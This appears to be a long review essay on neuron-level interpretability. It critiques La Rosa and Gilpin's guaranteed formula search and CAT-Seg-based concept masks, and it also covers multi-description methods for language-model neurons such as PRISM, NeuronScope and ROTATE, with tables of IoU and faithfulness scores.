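La Rosa and Gilpin describe this time as comparable to that of plain beam search. This holds for all three networks they timed on Broden, though the guaranteed search was somewhat slower on AlexNet (6,949 seconds against 6,673) and DenseNet-161 (7,699 against 6,556). But plain beam search was already outdated by 2023. Beam search with MMESH takes under two minutes, so the guaranteed search is about 56 times slower. For all 512 units of the ResNet-18 layer, the guaranteed search would take about 34 days on one card, compared with about 15 hours for beam search with MMESH.

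The new bounds also speed up beam search when formulas are long. On ADE20k, raising the maximum length from three concepts to 20 increased the time per unit from 0.6 to 27 minutes with MMESH, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 minutes with the new bounds. Widening the beam from five to 20 increased MMESH's time from 0.6 to 2.8 minutes and left the new version's at about 0.2. The new version needs no rectangles, so it could work on inputs other than images. It reads the annotations only when it computes an exact score. Like MMESH, it finds the best formula only within the beam.

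### What beam search had missed

With Broden as the probing dataset, beam search returned a different formula from the guaranteed search for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. La Rosa and Gilpin's slides also report 26% for EfficientViT, a newer network based partly on the transformer design used in language models. La Rosa and Gilpin sort the differences into three kinds.

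| Network | Formulas that differ | Different concepts | Same concepts, different IoU | Same concepts, same IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% |

(The last three columns are shares of the formulas that differ. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

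The formula found by beam search and the best formula usually use different concepts. For unit 87 in ResNet-18, beam search returned "(alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall" (IoU 0.079), while the best formula is "(floor AND corridor) OR alley" (IoU 0.091). The best formula suggests that the unit responds to the floors of corridors, which the beam search formula indicates only indirectly, by excluding walls.

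In the second kind, beam search finds the right concepts but doesn't combine them in the best way. For one unit, it returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, whereas "(white AND table) OR sink" gets 0.040. La Rosa and Gilpin regard such explanations as quite close to the optimal ones. When they explained the strongest of the five activation ranges in DenseNet-161 instead of the top 0.5%, these cases rose from none to 25% of the differences.

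In the third kind, the formulas have the same IoU but imply different things about the unit. Beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula implies that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. Broden has no such pictures, so La Rosa and Gilpin call that part of the explanation "unverified". The second formula excludes only flowers in dining rooms, which occur in the dataset.

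This is a problem of faithfulness, because the formula implies something about when the unit is inactive that the data can't support. Both formulas have the highest possible IoU, so both are optimal by definition and the search hasn't really failed to find the best formula. Excluding these cases, beam search missed the best IoU for about 7% of units in ResNet-18 and 28% in DenseNet-161. Unverified exclusions are also easy to find without the guaranteed search, by checking whether each excluded concept ever overlaps the concepts it is excluded from.

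For each of the three older networks, the appendix lists the first nine cases where the best formula differs from the one beam search found. These 27 cases are consistent with beam search's weakness at finding formulas that use AND. The best formula uses AND in 20 of them, and the beam search formula in nine. In 11 cases the best formula has the form "(X OR Y) AND Z", such as "(black OR red) AND ceiling" for an AlexNet unit, but none of the beam search formulas do. To build that AlexNet formula, the search would have to keep "black OR red", which covers a huge area and has a very low IoU until AND restricts it to ceilings. Beam search instead started from "ceiling AND black" and added "pagoda".

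### How much the misses matter

The guaranteed search improves IoU only slightly. For ResNet-18, La Rosa and Gilpin report an average of 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the guaranteed search. These averages presumably cover only the units whose formula changed, because the nine listed examples have similar averages, 0.073 and 0.076. Averaged over all the units in the layer, the gain would be less than 0.001.

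Poor searching therefore explains very little of the activity that three-concept formulas leave out in ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas had suggested other reasons why their formulas fall short: noise, mistakes by the unit or missing concepts. Results based on averages, such as the comparison between one-concept and three-concept formulas, would hardly change with a perfect search.

The effect on individual units can be larger. Roughly one in four AlexNet units is given a formula other than the best one, usually with different concepts. This matters to anyone who plans to act on the formula, for example by pasting one of its concepts into a photograph to fool the network.

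A higher score doesn't always mean a better description. For ResNet-18 unit 39, beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.0435. The optimal formula, with 0.0466, is "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool". For unit 41, beam search returned a formula that uses butcher's shop, rubble and meat, while the optimal formula, "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", scores 0.0004 higher. Most readers would probably find the beam search formulas more coherent. Those formulas may also be less accurate, since a unit can respond to an odd mixture of things, but a gain of 0.0004 is weak evidence that unit 41 responds to pink mountains.

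The rates of 9–39% may overstate the problem in earlier work, for two reasons. La Rosa and Gilpin used a beam width of five, half that of Mu and Andreas, and a wider beam would probably have found some of the missing formulas. The highest rate, for DenseNet-161, also comes from units that the formulas barely describe. Seven of the nine DenseNet-161 examples have an optimal IoU below 0.04, the traditional threshold for calling a unit interpretable, compared with four of nine for AlexNet and none for ResNet-18. When every formula fits badly, many have almost the same score, so it matters little which one ranks first.

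### Where the guaranteed search slows down

Units with a low IoU are also the slowest to explain. The search saves time by finding one clearly good formula early and discarding every formula that can't match it. If the best IoU is below 0.04, or if the activations match only a default label such as a union of colours, no such formula exists and the list of remaining candidates becomes very long. La Rosa and Gilpin advise against using the guaranteed search for these units, because it is debatable whether finding the best of many poor explanations justifies the search time.

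A similar problem arises when almost every input has several concepts, because all the exact counts come from pixels with only one concept. Mu and Andreas's sentence network is an extreme case, where the search would have to rely almost entirely on the loose bounds.

Long formulas are difficult too. The bounds allow for such large improvements from added concepts that most short formulas look promising, so the search tries nearly all formulas of one length before moving on to the next. This is manageable at three concepts, but La Rosa and Gilpin say it could make long explanations infeasible. The guarantee is therefore hardest to get for long formulas such as Mu and Andreas's ten-concept ones, where beam search has the most chances to miss the best formula.

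One remedy is to run beam search first and use the guaranteed search only on units with a reasonable IoU. Another is to switch to beam search when the list grows too long, then use its result as a starting point. If beam search finds a good formula, the guaranteed search starts with a high score that candidates must beat, so it can discard more of them at each step.

### Optimal among which formulas

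The guarantee covers only formulas that meet the three assumptions and the length limit. Because formulas must grow by one concept at a time, the search excludes even some three-concept formulas, such as "bed AND NOT (pillow AND white)", meaning a bed except for any white pillows. One of these might fit a unit better than any formula in the search. La Rosa and Gilpin think that describing units with several parallel behaviours would probably require both longer formulas and dropping the one-at-a-time rule.

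The best formula also depends on the activation range and the images. A unit with five ranges has five optimal formulas. The guaranteed search picks the highest-scoring formula out of 15 billion, so it has more opportunities than beam search to fit chance patterns in the dataset. For ResNet-18 unit 45, both searches found houses and roofs, but beam search excluded manufactured homes (IoU 0.1632) and the guaranteed search excluded outdoor garages (0.1633). A new set of photographs could easily reverse the order of these two scores.

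La Rosa and Gilpin suggest returning every formula whose score is close to the best, which would describe a unit like this one better. The search could do this with a small change: deleting only entries whose upper bound is more than a chosen margin below the best score. It would take longer and give people more formulas to read, but they would see that garages and manufactured homes are nearly tied.

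A search can only combine concepts on its list, so the optimal formula for the vertical-rails unit would still be a list of things that have rails.

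## Choosing the concepts an explanation may use, 2017–2025

Every formula combines existing annotated masks, so a search cannot return a concept that is missing from the annotations. This is why Mu and Andreas obtained the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for a unit that detects vertical rails.

A longer formula or a better search would not fix this. If two pixels have exactly the same labels, every formula includes both or leaves out both. For example, if one pixel shows a rail on a bus and another shows a tyre, but both are labelled only "autobus", no formula can separate them.

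Suppose a unit fires on vertical rails and nothing else, on 100 pixels in total, and no pixel has more than one label.

| Label | Area | Pixels that show rails |
|---|---|---|
| cradle | 80 | 40 |
| fire escape | 60 | 30 |
| autobus | 100 | 30 |

The best formula joins all three concepts with OR. It covers all 100 active pixels and 140 inactive ones, so its IoU is 100/240, or 0.42. The unit detects rails perfectly, but its low score makes it look unreliable. If rails were annotated, that concept alone would score 1.

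The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the IoU that a formula of any length can reach for a given unit. The bound comes from grouping pixels that have identical sets of labels and adding the groups one by one, starting with those where the unit is active most often, for as long as the IoU rises. If the bound is far above the formula's score, the formula may be too short or the search too limited. A low bound means that the unit is noisy or the list lacks the right concepts. Rare combinations of labels would raise the bound by chance, so a low bound is more informative than a high one.

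### The same units on other pictures

A unit's explanation depends on the images used to probe the network as well as on the list of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied Network Dissection twice to the same scene-recognition ResNet-18, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both parts of Broden. These are some of the 123 units they compared.

| Unit | Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
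|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

The labels for the first two units are at least related, but the other three pairs have little in common. The paper's main text counts 60 of the 123 pairs as very different, while its appendix counts 69.

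With ADE20k, seven of the 123 units got the label "pool table". With Pascal, the same seven got airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV monitor. Mu and Andreas had also used ADE20k to probe their ResNet-18, and "pool table" was the most common single label there too. ADE20k's pool tables are probably easy for many units to match, perhaps because they are large, flat patches of one colour.

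Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the labels differ because the images in the two datasets show different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

A polysemantic unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could also explain the results, if each dataset reveals only one of these responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only seven of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels. I don't think this test rules it out. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so if horses filled 0.02% of a dataset, "horse" could score at most 0.04 there, even if the unit fired on every horse. A fairer test would measure how often the unit fires on the few horses in ADE20k.

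Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how well each dataset represents the network's usual inputs. They retrained the network's final layer on each dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network agreed with the original on 75.7% of pictures for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. They recommend probing a network with pictures like those it was trained on, but admit that this is hard because few datasets have concept labels.

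### Masks drawn by a segmentation model

La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method does not need masks drawn by people. The user chooses any collection of pictures and lists the concepts to look for, and a segmentation model draws the masks. Bau, Zhu and colleagues had already used a segmentation model in 2020, but it could mark only the concepts it had been trained on.

The method goes as follows.

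1. The user lists concepts in one or more sets, usually one for each level of detail, such as objects, parts and colours.
2. For each set, the segmentation model assigns every pixel to the concept in the set that fits it best.
3. The program turns the result into a yes/no mask for each concept.
4. The usual search looks for the best formula in each of five activation ranges, with at most three concepts, a beam width of five and MMESH to save time.
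5. The user may read the formulas, change the lists and start again.

Because the model processes each set separately, it can label a pixel on a white cat as both "cat" and "white". If "cat" and "animal" were in the same set, the model could assign only one of them to a pixel, so La Rosa and Gilpin recommend putting concepts with different levels of detail in separate sets.

Their main experiments use the segmentation model *CAT-Seg* (Cho, Shin and colleagues, 2023). It builds on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. CAT-Seg measures how similar each part of the picture is to each concept's name, which gives a rough mask for every concept, and refines the masks with further layers. Cho and colleagues trained it on 118,000 pictures with 171 categories, but it accepts any phrase.

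The masks from its large version overlap only partly with human masks, with an average IoU of 0.379 for ADE20k's 150 most frequent categories and 0.160 for a longer list of 847.

Someone still has to choose which concepts to try, because the list can't include a whole dictionary. The model temporarily stores a score for every concept at every pixel, which would take about 10 gigabytes for a 512 × 512 pixel picture and 10,000 concepts, at four bytes per score.

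### Scores on ADE20k

ADE20k has human masks, so La Rosa and Gilpin could check whether replacing them with masks from a segmentation model lowers the scores. They explained all 512 units of a ResNet-18 layer using human masks, masks from CAT-Seg, and masks from a "closed" segmentation model limited to the categories of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the average IoU.

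| Range | Human masks | Closed model | CAT-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

(The paper's main table repeats CAT-Seg's range 2 scores for range 3. The figure here comes from its appendix.)

CAT-Seg's masks score slightly worse than human masks in the two weakest ranges, where many formulas are default labels anyway, and slightly better in the other three. In the strongest range, recall rises from 0.183 to 0.214 and precision hardly changes. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that using model masks causes no significant loss of quality.

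But they scored each formula on the masks it came from, so the table shows how well units match the regions CAT-Seg labels as beds, which may not all be beds. The two networks could make the same mistakes. If both CAT-Seg and a unit confuse vertical tanks with arcade machines, "arcade machine" will score too high. Searching with CAT-Seg's masks and then scoring the formulas on ADE20k's human masks would show how much of the match is real.

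The result also depends on the list of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison with 50 units on six other sets of annotations, including Pascal VOC, which has only 20 kinds of object. CAT-Seg's masks raised the average IoU from 0.077 to 0.189 in the weakest range but lowered it from 0.077 to 0.051 in the strongest, where precision also fell from 0.106 to 0.058.

Forced labelling probably explains both changes. The human masks leave most of a picture unlabelled, but CAT-Seg must assign every pixel a label, and with only 20 available it may label a wall as part of a sofa. Its larger masks overlap more with broad, weak activity but fit narrow, strong activity worse. La Rosa and Gilpin describe the results as comparable across all the datasets, which seems too generous for this dataset.

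### Bird species

The method is more useful where no suitable human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, using photos from CUB, a standard dataset for the task. They compared CAT-Seg with the closed model on the same photos, and with human masks on ADE20k images. These are the averages for the two strongest ranges.

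| Range | Masks | IoU | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human (ADE20k pictures) | 0.063 | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| 4 | Closed model | 0.091 | 0.571 | 0.100 |
| 4 | CAT-Seg | 0.113 | 0.356 | 0.147 |
| 5 | Human (ADE20k pictures) | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| 5 | Closed model | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |
| 5 | CAT-Seg | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

The closed model has a label for "bird" but none for species or bird parts, so its formulas cover most of the area where a unit is active and a large area where it is not. In the strongest activation range, a typical unit is active on only about 3% of the area its formula covers. CAT-Seg's formulas cover much less area, and their precision is about four times as high.

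The ADE20k pictures produced some strange labels, including "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, which were among the best matches in the strongest range. La Rosa and Gilpin call these hallucinations by the bird network, since CUB has no relevant pool tables or cars. An IoU of 0.328 is very high for this field, so the "pool table" label may well be faithful to the unit's behavior on ADE20k, but it is useless for explaining how the network distinguishes birds.

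CAT-Seg had an advantage that the other methods lacked, a list written for the task. La Rosa and Gilpin started from CUB's own categories and revised the list several times, ending with seven sets of bird concepts:

- species, such as "black footed albatross";
- colours of birds and backgrounds;
- shapes of whole birds, such as "long-legged bird";
- parts, such as "bird's wing";
- coloured parts, such as "blue bird's wing";
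- shapes of parts, such as "curved bird's bill";
- patterns on parts, such as "solid bird's breast".

They included "bird's" in the names of parts because it seemed to improve the masks. An eighth set contained ADE20k's concepts, so that a unit responding to water behind the bird could get the label "water". If the list had only bird concepts, every unit would appear to detect birds, and shortcuts would be harder to find.

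The improvement over the closed model therefore comes partly from CAT-Seg's flexibility and partly from the work that went into the list, and the comparison can't separate the two. It is also unclear how much of the revision relied on the photographs that La Rosa and Gilpin later used for scoring.

### What people thought of the formulas

La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 crowdworkers with experience of AI tasks to rate formulas for the strongest range, and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. Participants saw the regions where a unit was active and rated how many of the formula's concepts met a criterion, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

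- A concept is aligned if it appears in at least some of the active regions.
- It is precise if its level of detail matches what the regions show.
- It is relevant if it helps with the network's task, such as telling bird species apart.

| Network | Masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Closed model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
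| Scenes | CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human (ADE20k pictures) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Closed model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

("Precision" in this table is the participants' rating of detail, not the share of the formula's area where the unit is active.)

For scenes, CAT-Seg's formulas tied with the human-mask formulas on alignment, and the small differences in precision and relevance were not statistically significant. For birds, CAT-Seg's formulas were rated clearly lower than the closed model's on alignment, about the same on precision, and much higher on relevance (4.30 against 2.59).

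The ratings mostly reflect which concepts were on the list, so that win is less impressive than it looks. A participant who knows that the task is to identify bird species will probably rate "black footed albatross" as relevant whether or not the unit responds to albatrosses.

The closed model's better result on alignment also means little, because "bird" is in all its formulas for this network and in nearly every picture, so it is almost always aligned. Participants also saw only active regions, which favours broad labels. La Rosa and Gilpin add that people are reluctant to mark "bird" as imprecise even when the region shows only a wing, and that when a formula has one concept, people can only mark all of it or none of it.

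Each method also had its own 20 units per network, so some of the smaller differences between methods may come from the units. La Rosa and Gilpin chose this design partly because showing several formulas for the same bird unit would have been unfair to the ADE20k formula. They conclude that numerical scores should remain the main way to evaluate formulas.

### Why the two kinds of mask give different formulas

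Formulas can differ even when their average scores are similar. On ADE20k, the formulas from human masks and from CAT-Seg's masks shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts, from the weakest range to the strongest. Agreement was lowest in the strongest range, where the formulas are most specific. In the weak ranges, much of the agreement presumably comes from default labels.

La Rosa and Gilpin looked into the 44% that differed in the strongest range. They used WordNet to replace each pair of conflicting concepts with a broader term, then redrew the masks and repeated the search. After three rounds, the list shrank from 150 concepts to 101. They then measured how often the remaining conflicting concepts appeared in the same pictures.

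| Relation between the conflicting concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| A broader term in WordNet covers both | 4% |
| They appear together in more than 75% of the pictures | 8% |
| They appear together in more than 50% | 17% |
| They appear together less often or never | 19% |

(The shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% they should explain.)

La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two rows to differences in the level of detail. For one unit, human masks gave "CD player" and CAT-Seg's gave "video player", which are probably two names for the same object. But their examples for the second row include "traffic light" and "road", which are different things that often appear together, so only the 4% is good evidence that just the names differ.

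The last two rows are mostly cases where the list had no suitable concept. For one such unit, the two methods chose different objects, but the active regions in both sets of pictures showed very similar patterns. As with the vertical rails, when the right concept is missing, several substitutes fit about equally badly, and a small change in the masks can change which one is chosen. Disagreement between two sets of masks could therefore be a useful sign that a unit needs a new concept.

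Some disagreement would occur anyway, since many formulas have nearly identical scores. Two groups of human annotators might not produce the same formulas either. Without a comparison between two such groups, it is hard to say how bad 56% is.

### Adding a missing concept

If the list lacks a concept, the user can add it. La Rosa and Gilpin call this refinement and demonstrate it on unit 1 of the scene network. The unit's formula contained "trade name" and had an IoU of 0.093. They compared pictures where "trade name" contributed to the formula with pictures where the unit was active but the rest of the formula didn't hold. The unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which ADE20k's list lacks. After they added these and had CAT-Seg redraw the masks, the new formula included both concepts and had a higher IoU.

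They argue that the result stays faithful because the user changes the list of concepts and not the explanation. If someone adds "giraffe" and the unit doesn't respond to giraffes, the search will ignore it. This is a good answer to the worry that users could write the explanation they want, but it doesn't show that the concept with the best score is the right one.

A user who keeps adding concepts may eventually find something that fits by chance. Yan and colleagues derived limits for errors in IoU. With 1,000 relevant inputs and formulas of three concepts, the worst-case error is 0.102 for a list of 150 concepts and 0.103 for 160, so ten more concepts hardly matter if the user chose them in advance. But in refinement, the user chooses them after seeing where the unit fires, so the calculation should include every concept the user might have added. With 10,000 of those, the worst-case error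 is 0.129.

So the danger grows slowly with the number of candidates, but these limits are large compared with an IoU of 0.093. A small rise in IoU on the pictures used to find the new concept is therefore weak evidence for it. The simplest safeguard is to look for missing concepts in one half of the pictures and score the new formula on the other half.

Labels that fit units on one dataset can fail on new pictures. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) chose labels for 64 units using one dataset and tested them on pictures from Google Images. A label passed if at least 80% of the pictures of the labelled thing activated the unit, and only 32 did. A label can pass this test and still be too narrow. The unit labelled "snowy mountain" was activated by 95% of the snowy mountain pictures, but also by 53% of the other pictures.

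Repeating the search on resampled pictures, as Yan and colleagues propose, cannot replace this kind of test, because their guarantee assumes that the right concept is already on the list. If it isn't, every run might return the same wrong label.

Errors by the segmentation model are a more serious problem for refinement. CAT-Seg gives each pixel only one concept per set, so a new concept takes pixels away from the old ones. This can raise a formula's IoU even if the formula doesn't use the new concept. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, and "trade name" covers 300 pixels, 60 of them active. Its IoU is 60/340, or 0.18. The user adds "shop window", which takes 150 of those 300 pixels, ten of them active. "Trade name" now covers 150 pixels, 50 of them active, so its IoU rises to 50/200, or 0.25.

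This is an improvement if the 150 pixels really show shop windows, but if CAT-Seg mislabeled them, the higher score comes from a mistake. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that segmentation errors can affect explanations in this way, though in their experiments refinement mainly changed which concepts the formulas excluded. They also warn that the segmentation model will mislabel anything in a picture that the concept list doesn't cover. Adding "background" and "other" to the list helps only if the model learned to use such labels.

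A concept that a user has just invented has no human-drawn masks, so segmentation quality can't be checked in the usual way. Marking the concept by hand on a few dozen images would make a check possible. These should include images where the unit doesn't fire, because a mask that is accurate only where the unit fires would inflate the score.

Refinement works best for things that are easy to name and outline, such as shop windows. Open-vocabulary models usually learn from phrases like "a photo of a" followed by an object, and La Rosa and Gilpin found that these models are worse at patterns and other abstract concepts. Rewording the phrases made the masks and the explanations worse. A user could now add "vertical rails" to the list, but CAT-Seg might not find them.

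## Several descriptions per neuron, or a different component, 2023–2026

A unit that responds to several unrelated things needs a long formula even when the concept list covers all of them. For unit 368 in ResNet-18, the search returned formulas about a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. Researchers can describe each part of such a unit's behaviour separately, or they can explain a different component, such as a direction in activation space, which might need fewer concepts.

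Recent work on both mostly concerns language models. The unit is usually a neuron in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, and the explanation is a sentence instead of a formula. A list of sentences works like an OR formula because it covers any text that fits at least one of them, so it can be too narrow or too broad in the same ways.

### One sentence per neuron

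Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) produced the descriptions that Huang and colleagues later tested. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, they showed GPT-4 excerpts with a neuron's activation on each token and had it write one description of the pattern. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

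A single sentence is a poor description of a neuron that responds to several patterns, because it either describes one pattern and misses the rest or is vague enough to fit them all.

### Clustering the texts that activate a neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes five descriptions per neuron.

1. Run the model on web text in excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt.
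2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1% of these averages.
3. Turn each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five clusters with K-means.
4. Give a language model the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the strongest tokens marked, and have it describe what they share.

La Rosa and colleagues also used K-means with five clusters, but they clustered activation values. PRISM clusters texts by content, so texts on different subjects can get separate descriptions even if they activate the neuron equally strongly.

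OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as one that might respond to just one thing, but its PRISM descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. But clustering by content can also exaggerate variety. A neuron that fires on the word "a" will fire in texts about cooking, sport and travel, and K-means always returns five clusters. If the language model describes the texts' subjects instead of the marked words, one pattern will look like five. PRISM measures variety by how similar the five descriptions are, and for neurons in a Llama model the similarity was often close to that of randomly chosen descriptions. Those neurons may be very polysemantic, or the clusters may mostly reflect subject matter.

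The team scored the descriptions by adapting the generated-picture test to text. A language model writes ten texts from each description, and the score is again AUC, the chance that a generated text activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does. Each row is an average over about 60 neurons or sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions.

| Components | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Earlier method |
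|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE directions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, SAE directions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

(The earlier method is that of Bills and colleagues in the first row and that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues in the others.)

Picking the best of five descriptions raises the score even if all five are wrong, which accounts for part of the high GPT-2 XL score in the first column. When the team gave neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, and the mean over all five was 0.52. The best-of-five score of 0.85 is therefore 0.20 above its control, while the earlier method's 0.64 is about 0.12 above the comparable control of 0.52. A typical PRISM description scores 0.65, about the same as the single sentence it replaces.

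Five descriptions of that quality would still be an improvement if they covered more of what the neuron does. This score doesn't measure that coverage (recall), because it never checks for texts that activate the neuron but fit none of the descriptions. It does penalise a description that fits texts on which the neuron is inactive.

The low scores for SAE directions may partly come from the paper's formula, which counts a tie as a loss. An SAE direction is exactly zero on most text, so many comparisons between a generated text and an ordinary one would be ties, and the score could fall below 0.5 even for a harmless description. This might explain the 0.43 for Gemma 2.

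The PRISM team also looked at weaker activations. For GPT-2 XL, descriptions written from the top quarter of excerpts scored as well as those from the top 1%, but the average score for the lower three quarters was only 0.53–0.56, barely above the 0.52 for mismatched descriptions. The team concludes that description quality rises with activation strength, but the test can't assess descriptions of weak activations. A correct description of what makes a neuron fire weakly should produce texts that make it fire weakly, and these will rarely activate it more than ordinary texts do. A description that perfectly reproduced activations at the 40th percentile would score about 0.40. A suitable score would have to reward texts whose activations fall within the right range, as precision did in the five-range method.

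### Splitting a broad description into parts

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, start with a description that is broad on purpose and then take it apart.

1. GPT-4o reads strongly activating excerpts and writes raw explanations that keep every plausible trigger.
2. It splits these into single conditions, each in its own sentence.
3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and the most central one represents its group.
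4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest score.

A second model uses a candidate description to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on held-out texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Liu and colleagues studied 200 frequently active neurons in each of 12 layers, four from each of three models. Each layer's average score rose by 0.05–0.10 after the rewriting, from a range of 0.33–0.60 to 0.39–0.66. The method returned about five descriptions per neuron in Llama and between two and three in Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

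Liu and colleagues score only one baseline, the version without rewriting. They also print their descriptions beside single descriptions from an earlier method, but they don't score the earlier ones. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting helps, but not whether several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. Some of the gain may also come from selection, because the program picks the best of up to 40 candidates by their score on held-out texts. If the final score uses the same texts, it will be too high.

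The descriptions are not always separate parts, either. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, NeuronScope returned three:

- the token "Rolla", the name of a town in Missouri;
- towns linked to notable institutions;
- the names of any towns anywhere in the world.

The third description includes the other two, so joining all three with OR gives "any town". The earlier method's single sentence describes American cities with universities nearby, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. If the neuron detects such cities, the longer list is less precise than the sentence it was meant to improve on.

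Parts of an explanation can also be lost between the first step and the last. The first raw explanation for neuron 8893 is about calculation, with words like "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions it. They cover things such as comment symbols, plus signs, faulty code and unfinished code, which a more lenient reader might group under a single programming theme. Liu and colleagues don't report how often a condition is lost this way, which would directly measure lost completeness.

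The method starts from excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, so weak activations can appear only in the less active tokens of those excerpts. The held-out texts seem to come from the same collection, and if they do, silent inputs are limited in the same way. An overly broad description such as "any town" would then score only slightly lower, because the test would seldom include texts that mention an ordinary town without activating the neuron.

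### Reading the parts from the weights

Both methods can find only what their text collection contains. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) avoids this limit by decomposing the neuron's weights. Its method, ROTATE, uses the language model's fixed matrix for turning internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's weights by this matrix shows which tokens get the highest scores.

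They look for directions that favour only a few tokens, using kurtosis as the measure. For token scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, kurtosis is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴. It is about 1,000 if ten of 10,000 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, but only 1 if half of them score 1. In two models, the median kurtosis of neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept was at the 90th and 95th percentiles of random neurons from the same layers.

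1. Start with one of the neuron's weight vectors, w.
2. Search for a rotated copy v that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction to w, by minimising −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w). The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims.
3. Hide the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search finds something else, and repeat until there are 50 parts.
4. Have a language model describe each part from its 50 top tokens and the texts that most activate it.

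The first three steps need no text. The fourth does, so the descriptions still depend partly on the collection.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested faithfulness and completeness separately, on 100 random neurons in each of four layers. For faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 texts that fit a description and 40 that didn't, and the description passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

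To test completeness, they took 100 of the 1,000 texts that most activated a neuron. For each text, they found the part of the neuron that best matched the model's internal state where the neuron activated. Another language model, acting as judge, was given the text and five descriptions, one of that part and four of parts of other neurons, and chose the one that best explained the activation. The baseline replaces the neuron's 50 parts with the SAE directions most similar to its weights. The table gives the better of two versions of this baseline.

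| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE did better everywhere, but more than half of its descriptions in Gemma 2 failed the faithfulness test. Random baselines passed it 17–25% of the time.

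The completeness scores need a correction for guessing. If the judge recognises the right description for a share s of the texts and guesses at random among five descriptions for the rest, its score is s + (1 − s)/5. Scores of 0.49–0.60 would then mean that it recognises the right description for 36–50% of the texts. Avrahamy and colleagues' conclusion that the parts cover most of a neuron's top activations therefore seems too generous.

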